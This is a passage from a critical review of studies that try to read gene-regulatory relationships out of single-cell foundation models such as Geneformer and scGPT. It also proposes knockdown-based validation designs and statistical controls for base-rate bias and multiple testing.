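A null result could also come from an insensitive test. To check, Kendiukhov simulated cells with known regulatory links and ran the same analysis. Adding the scores for gene pairs raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the method can detect such links. But the simulation was easier than real data because it rescaled every gene so that variance did not help identify the targets.

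#### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known targets of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off. The known targets came from TRRUST, a curated database. Removing the 50 best heads lowered the knockdown AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant. Removing 20 random heads instead lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that these supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones and that the network stores the relevant information redundantly.

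A simpler explanation may be that the scores after ablation come from layer 13, where the score for attention equals the baseline of 0.704. Removing anything later in the network would then not affect them, which would explain why the AUROC stayed at exactly 0.704 when Kendiukhov removed all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward updates in layers 13 to 15. Recovery of TRRUST targets is strongest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score, whereas most random heads come before layer 13. Choosing the random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would test this.

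In scGPT, removing heads did reduce performance on a related measure, the recovery of TRRUST targets. Removing the top 20 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 to 0.101 across three tissues, and removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.063 to 0.077. Removing the top heads caused a larger drop in only one tissue, and the differences were within the variation between random draws. This supports the conclusion that the top heads are no more important than random ones, but not the stronger claim that they can be removed without reducing performance.

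#### Known targets

Attention did better on the first question. In Geneformer's last layer, it distinguished a transcription factor's known targets from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.672, and the AUROC was above 0.5 for all nine factors tested. Some of this kind of signal reflects the expression of individual genes. In one K562 analysis, the AUROC for known targets fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed the part of the signal that expression properties could explain.

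The two questions can have different answers because a real regulatory link may produce little change after a knockdown, for example if the cell compensates. Neither answer distinguishes repressed targets from activated ones, because attention weights are never negative and Kendiukhov used the absolute value of the correlations.

### Sparse features know pathways better than regulators

Hidden states might hold regulatory information that attention weights lack. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, broke the hidden states of both models into sparse autoencoder features, 82,525 for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov then checked whether the 20 genes that most activated each feature shared database terms, such as a pathway or a group of interacting proteins, more often than expected by chance. Depending on the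 layer, 29% to 59% of features matched at least one term.

Many of these features also affect Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov set 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 to zero, one at a time. The median ratio of the effect on genes that belonged to the feature's label to the effect on other genes was 2.36. The ratio for scGPT was 0.98, but that test gave every gene the same expression value, so it may have missed real effects.

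The regulatory test used K562 cells in which CRISPRi had silenced one of 100 genes. Kendiukhov ran these cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity differed from that in control cells. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 knockdowns. Of the silenced genes, 48 were transcription factors with targets in TRRUST. The changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of these 48 (6.2%), below the study's 30% criterion for success.

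Kendiukhov trained another autoencoder on cells from several tissues to test whether the first was at fault. The number of matches rose from 3 to 5, but this looks more like random variation than improvement, because five factors gained a match and three lost one. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's own representations are the bottleneck.

The high detection rate is unsurprising, because a knockdown changes the cell's expression profile, which is the model's input. The low match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because each knockdown had only 20 cells and changed an average of 2.54 features, which left few chances for a match, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets. The experiment doesn't support reading Geneformer's features as regulatory programs, but it was too small to rule out that reading.

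### Activation or repression?

A claim of repression depends on the sign of the effect, and the few studies that tested signs had little success.

Kendiukhov traced signed links between features in Geneformer and scGPT, although "inhibitory" there means that removing one feature weakens another. Kendiukhov converted the links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of these predictions with the K562 screen. The predicted direction was right in 56.4% of cases, and the correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was only 0.038.

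Kendiukhov compares the 56.4% with a chance level of 50%, but this is correct only if increases and decreases are equally common in at least one of the two sets. About three-quarters of the links were negative. If the gene pairs had the same proportion, and 63% of the measured changes were decreases, random pairing would already give

0.75 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 56.5%

Knowing the share of decreases in the screen would therefore show how much of the 6.4-point advantage is real. In another comparison, for 36 of 599 silenced genes, significantly more of the predicted targets responded than expected. Kendiukhov used an uncorrected 5% threshold, at which about 30 genes would pass by chance.

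#### A simulation with known signs

Real regulatory networks are only partly known, so in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully specified network. They trained an scGPT model from scratch on the simulated cells and attached a second neural network that predicts the effect of a perturbation. They then traced each prediction back to the input to give every input gene a positive or negative relevance score.

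The scores for the perturbed gene identified its direct targets somewhat better than chance. To measure chance, the researchers rewired the network 999 times, keeping each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. The scores fitted the real network better than any rewired one (p = 0.001), but they did not recover whether a target's expression rose or fell. The sign of a number inside a model therefore may not match the sign of a regulatory effect, even when the true network is simple and the training data are plentiful. The model was only moderately accurate, so a more accurate one might give better results.

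The same paper also reports a more realistic version of the test, which treated regulatory status as known for only the six most strongly changed genes per perturbation. The model's scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled perturbations, but they did no better on the real network than on rewired ones. The scores had picked out genes that change a lot, without distinguishing direct targets from the rest. Without the rewired networks as a control, this would have looked like a discovery of regulators.

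#### Reading the sign from DNA

CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) describes a small test of whether a classifier could use sparse autoencoder features from the DNA model Evo 2 to separate the promoters of activated genes from those of repressed genes. Promoters are the stretches of DNA just before a gene that contain many of its switches. The test used 50 promoters of each kind per species, taken from genes that experiments had shown to be activated or repressed by a regulator.

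The AUROC was 0.506 for the plant *Arabidopsis* and 0.570 for humans. With 50 genes in each group, an uninformative classifier would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of cases. Both results are compatible with chance, but the test could easily have missed a modest signal. The human result is harder to interpret because the same features could barely distinguish human promoters from the genes themselves (0.545). The features made that distinction much better in *Arabidopsis* (0.889), so the near-chance result there is more informative.

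CAIRN Institute argues that the sign of an effect, activation or repression, depends on both the regulator and the gene, since one factor can activate a promoter that another represses. This argument is more convincing than the experiment. If it is right, no reading of the promoter alone, negated or not, can show whether the gene is repressed. The prediction has to specify the regulator and the type of cell.

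#### A more optimistic result

*Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) reports better results from a model trained on CRISPRi data. According to the paper, the model's attention maps recover known regulatory structure without labels. For *TFRC*, a drug target not in the training data, the model's predictions agreed with clinical and preclinical findings in 5 of 10 functional categories.

The paper presents the other five categories as untested predictions. No category counts against the model under this scoring, so the five matches need a baseline, such as the number of categories that predictions for an unrelated gene would match. Training on knockdowns may still be promising, because training only on unperturbed cells does little to make a model separate cause from correlation.

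### The base-rate trap

Checking for overlap with a list of known targets is probably the most tempting way to validate a negated reading. Suppose a regulator has 200 known repressed targets among 20,000 genes, and the first 100 genes in the reading include 5 of them. A random list of 100 genes would contain 1 on average, and 5 or more about once in 300 tries (p ≈ 0.003).

But a negated reading doesn't draw from all genes equally. Repressed genes tend to have low expression, and so do the genes that a model of gene expression scores lowest. Suppose the reading draws only on 2,000 genes with low expression, and 100 of the 200 targets are among them:

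| | All genes | Genes with low expression |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Known targets | 200 | 100 |
| Targets expected in a random list of 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of finding 5 or more | 0.3% | 57% |

Five matches is now the number expected by chance. The list would need at least 10 matches to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The model may have learned only that these genes have low expression, which is already visible in the raw counts.

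The same problem arises with every property that the reading and the target list share. Well-studied genes appear more often in databases, for example, and genes from the same pathway often have similar expression levels. The comparison should therefore use a background of genes that the reading could plausibly have returned, matched to the listed genes on these properties.

### A fair test with knockdown data

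A negated reading lists genes but doesn't identify a regulator. In Geneformer, researchers can test a regulator, R, by deleting it from the cell's input list and running the model again, which is analogous to knocking R down in a cell. The genes whose relative scores rise most at the same hidden ranks are the ones R is predicted to repress. Deleting R also moves every gene below it up one place, so researchers should repeat the deletion with other genes of similar rank and subtract the average effect.

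The next step is to check whether expression of the predicted genes rises when CRISPRi silences R. Only successful knockdowns can test this. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen of human CD4+ T cells, a type of immune cell, that targeted 7,664 genes. Knockdown was significant for 79% of guides, but only 12% of the perturbations changed the expression of more than 10 genes, so for most regulators such a screen offers few responding genes to test a prediction against.

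#### Using a signed database

Databases of known links provide a second comparison if they record the sign of each link. One of the largest is CollecTRI, which Müller-Dott, Tsirvouli and colleagues (2023) present in *Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge*. It contains 43,175 signed links for 1,186 transcription factors. In their tests on 388 knockdown and knockout experiments, it identified changes in the factors' activity better than other public collections did.

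The signs are less certain than the format suggests. Only 19,541 links have a sign taken from publications about that specific link, and 5,694 of these are repressing. For the others, Müller-Dott and colleagues inferred the sign from the same factor's other links where they could, and otherwise set it to "activating". This default is reasonable for their purpose, since most links with a known sign are activating, but in a test of repression it would count a correct prediction as an error whenever a repressing link had been set to "activating" by default. It is safer to use only links whose sign comes from direct evidence.

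#### Choosing the comparison

Genes with low expression create another bias in a knockdown test. Expression near zero can hardly fall, so most of the changes a screen can detect in these genes are increases. A prediction that their expression will rise is therefore likely to be correct whichever regulator one silences.

Some genes also respond to almost any disturbance. Moonen and colleagues found that heat shock genes and genes in the p53 pathway changed in many knockdowns, probably as a general stress response. To remove both effects, researchers can compare the predicted genes with genes of similar expression, and the knockdown of R with other knockdowns:

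| Average change in expression (log2) | R silenced | Other genes silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted genes | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Matched genes | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Difference | +0.18 | +0.10 |

In this invented example, only 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 of the rise is specific to both the predicted genes and R. Looking at the predicted genes alone would give 0.30, almost four times as much.

The model's ranking also has to improve on simple predictors, including each gene's mean expression and variance, its frequency in the training data, and its correlation with R across unperturbed cells. For repression, the correlation ranking should start with the genes most negatively correlated with R. One regression can predict which genes rise after a knockdown using only these predictors, and a second can add the model's ranking. If the second does no better on held-out knockdowns, the reading fails at level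 3, however many known targets it contains.

Testing many regulators requires a correction. Among 300 regulators with no real signal, one would on average have a p-value as low as the 1 in 300 from the base-rate example. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values of m tests from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

k-th lowest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The procedure then accepts the first k results, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. If only one of 300 results stands out, its p-value has to be below about 0.00017. In the systematic evaluation, Kendiukhov applied this method to 95 hypothesis tests, and 63 remained significant. Researchers also have to count every layer, list length and threshold they try, unless they fixed them beforehand. Kendiukhov used brain data to choose Geneformer's layer 13 before looking at the K562 knockdowns.

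### New cells and a new experiment

A reading that works in K562 may depend on something peculiar to that cancer line. The next test should use cell types and donors that had no role in choosing the method. The RPE1 screen is one option. Moonen and colleagues used T cells from three donors, so a result can be checked in each. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* (Feng, Peets and colleagues, 2025) covers several human stem cell lines, so a test can hold out whole lines.

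A failure in a new cell type needs careful interpretation because regulation differs between cell types. If R represses G only in T cells, a correct model should predict repression there but not in K562. It is therefore best to run the reading separately on each cell type and write down the predictions before looking at the knockdown results. Comparing donors is a better test of noise, because most regulatory links in a given cell type should be the same across healthy people.

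The last step is a prospective experiment, because the researchers or the model's developers may know something about any existing dataset, even a held-out one. The researchers could choose 20 genes that the model predicts R will repress, that simple predictors rank low, and that no database lists as targets, along with 20 control genes with similar expression. They would publish both lists, and then a laboratory that doesn't know which list is which would silence R in cells from new donors and measure all 40 genes.

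Fixing the list in advance also allows a more sensitive measurement. In a separate part of their study, Moonen and colleagues sequenced only genes they had chosen beforehand, which detects weaker effects than sequencing everything.

With 20 genes in each group, the test would detect only a fairly large difference. If 8 predicted genes and 2 controls rise, the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. If only 5 predicted genes rise, it is about 0.20. Detecting a smaller difference would require more genes or more regulators.

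### What a knockdown can't settle

Suppose G does rise after the knockdown of R. There are at least three possible reasons:

- R binds near G and represses it directly.
- R activates another gene, X, and X represses G. In this case G is repressed, but by X.
- The loss of R stresses the cell, and the stress activates G. In this case nothing was repressing G.

Indirect effects like the last two are common. Moonen and colleagues started from 89 genes controlled by disease-related DNA elements, followed the effects from one knockdown to the next, and reached 56% of the genes tested within two steps. Most screens also measure cells days after the knockdown, when direct and indirect effects have mixed.

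Measuring expression soon after R is lost helps test whether R represses G directly, because direct targets should respond first. ChIP-seq can also help by showing whether R binds to the DNA near G. Binding isn't enough by itself, because a factor can bind near a gene without changing its expression, as Müller-Dott and colleagues note. An early change in G's expression and binding near G together make direct repression much more likely than either does alone.

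If G doesn't rise, R may still be a repressor of G. A second repressor may take over, much as one attention head can compensate for the removal of another. G may also lack an activator in these cells, so that lifting the repression has no visible effect. Finally, the knockdown may have been too weak, or there may have been too few cells to detect the change.

A missing database entry is equally ambiguous, because nobody has tested most pairs of regulators and genes. An unlisted prediction could be a false positive or a discovery, and counting all unlisted predictions as errors would penalise the ones that would be most useful.

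These problems make single genes poor tests of a method. They matter less for a long list of predicted genes with matched controls, because missed effects and missing entries should affect both groups about equally. If the predicted genes rise no more often than their controls across dozens of working knockdowns, redundancy and noise are no longer convincing explanations for the method's failure.
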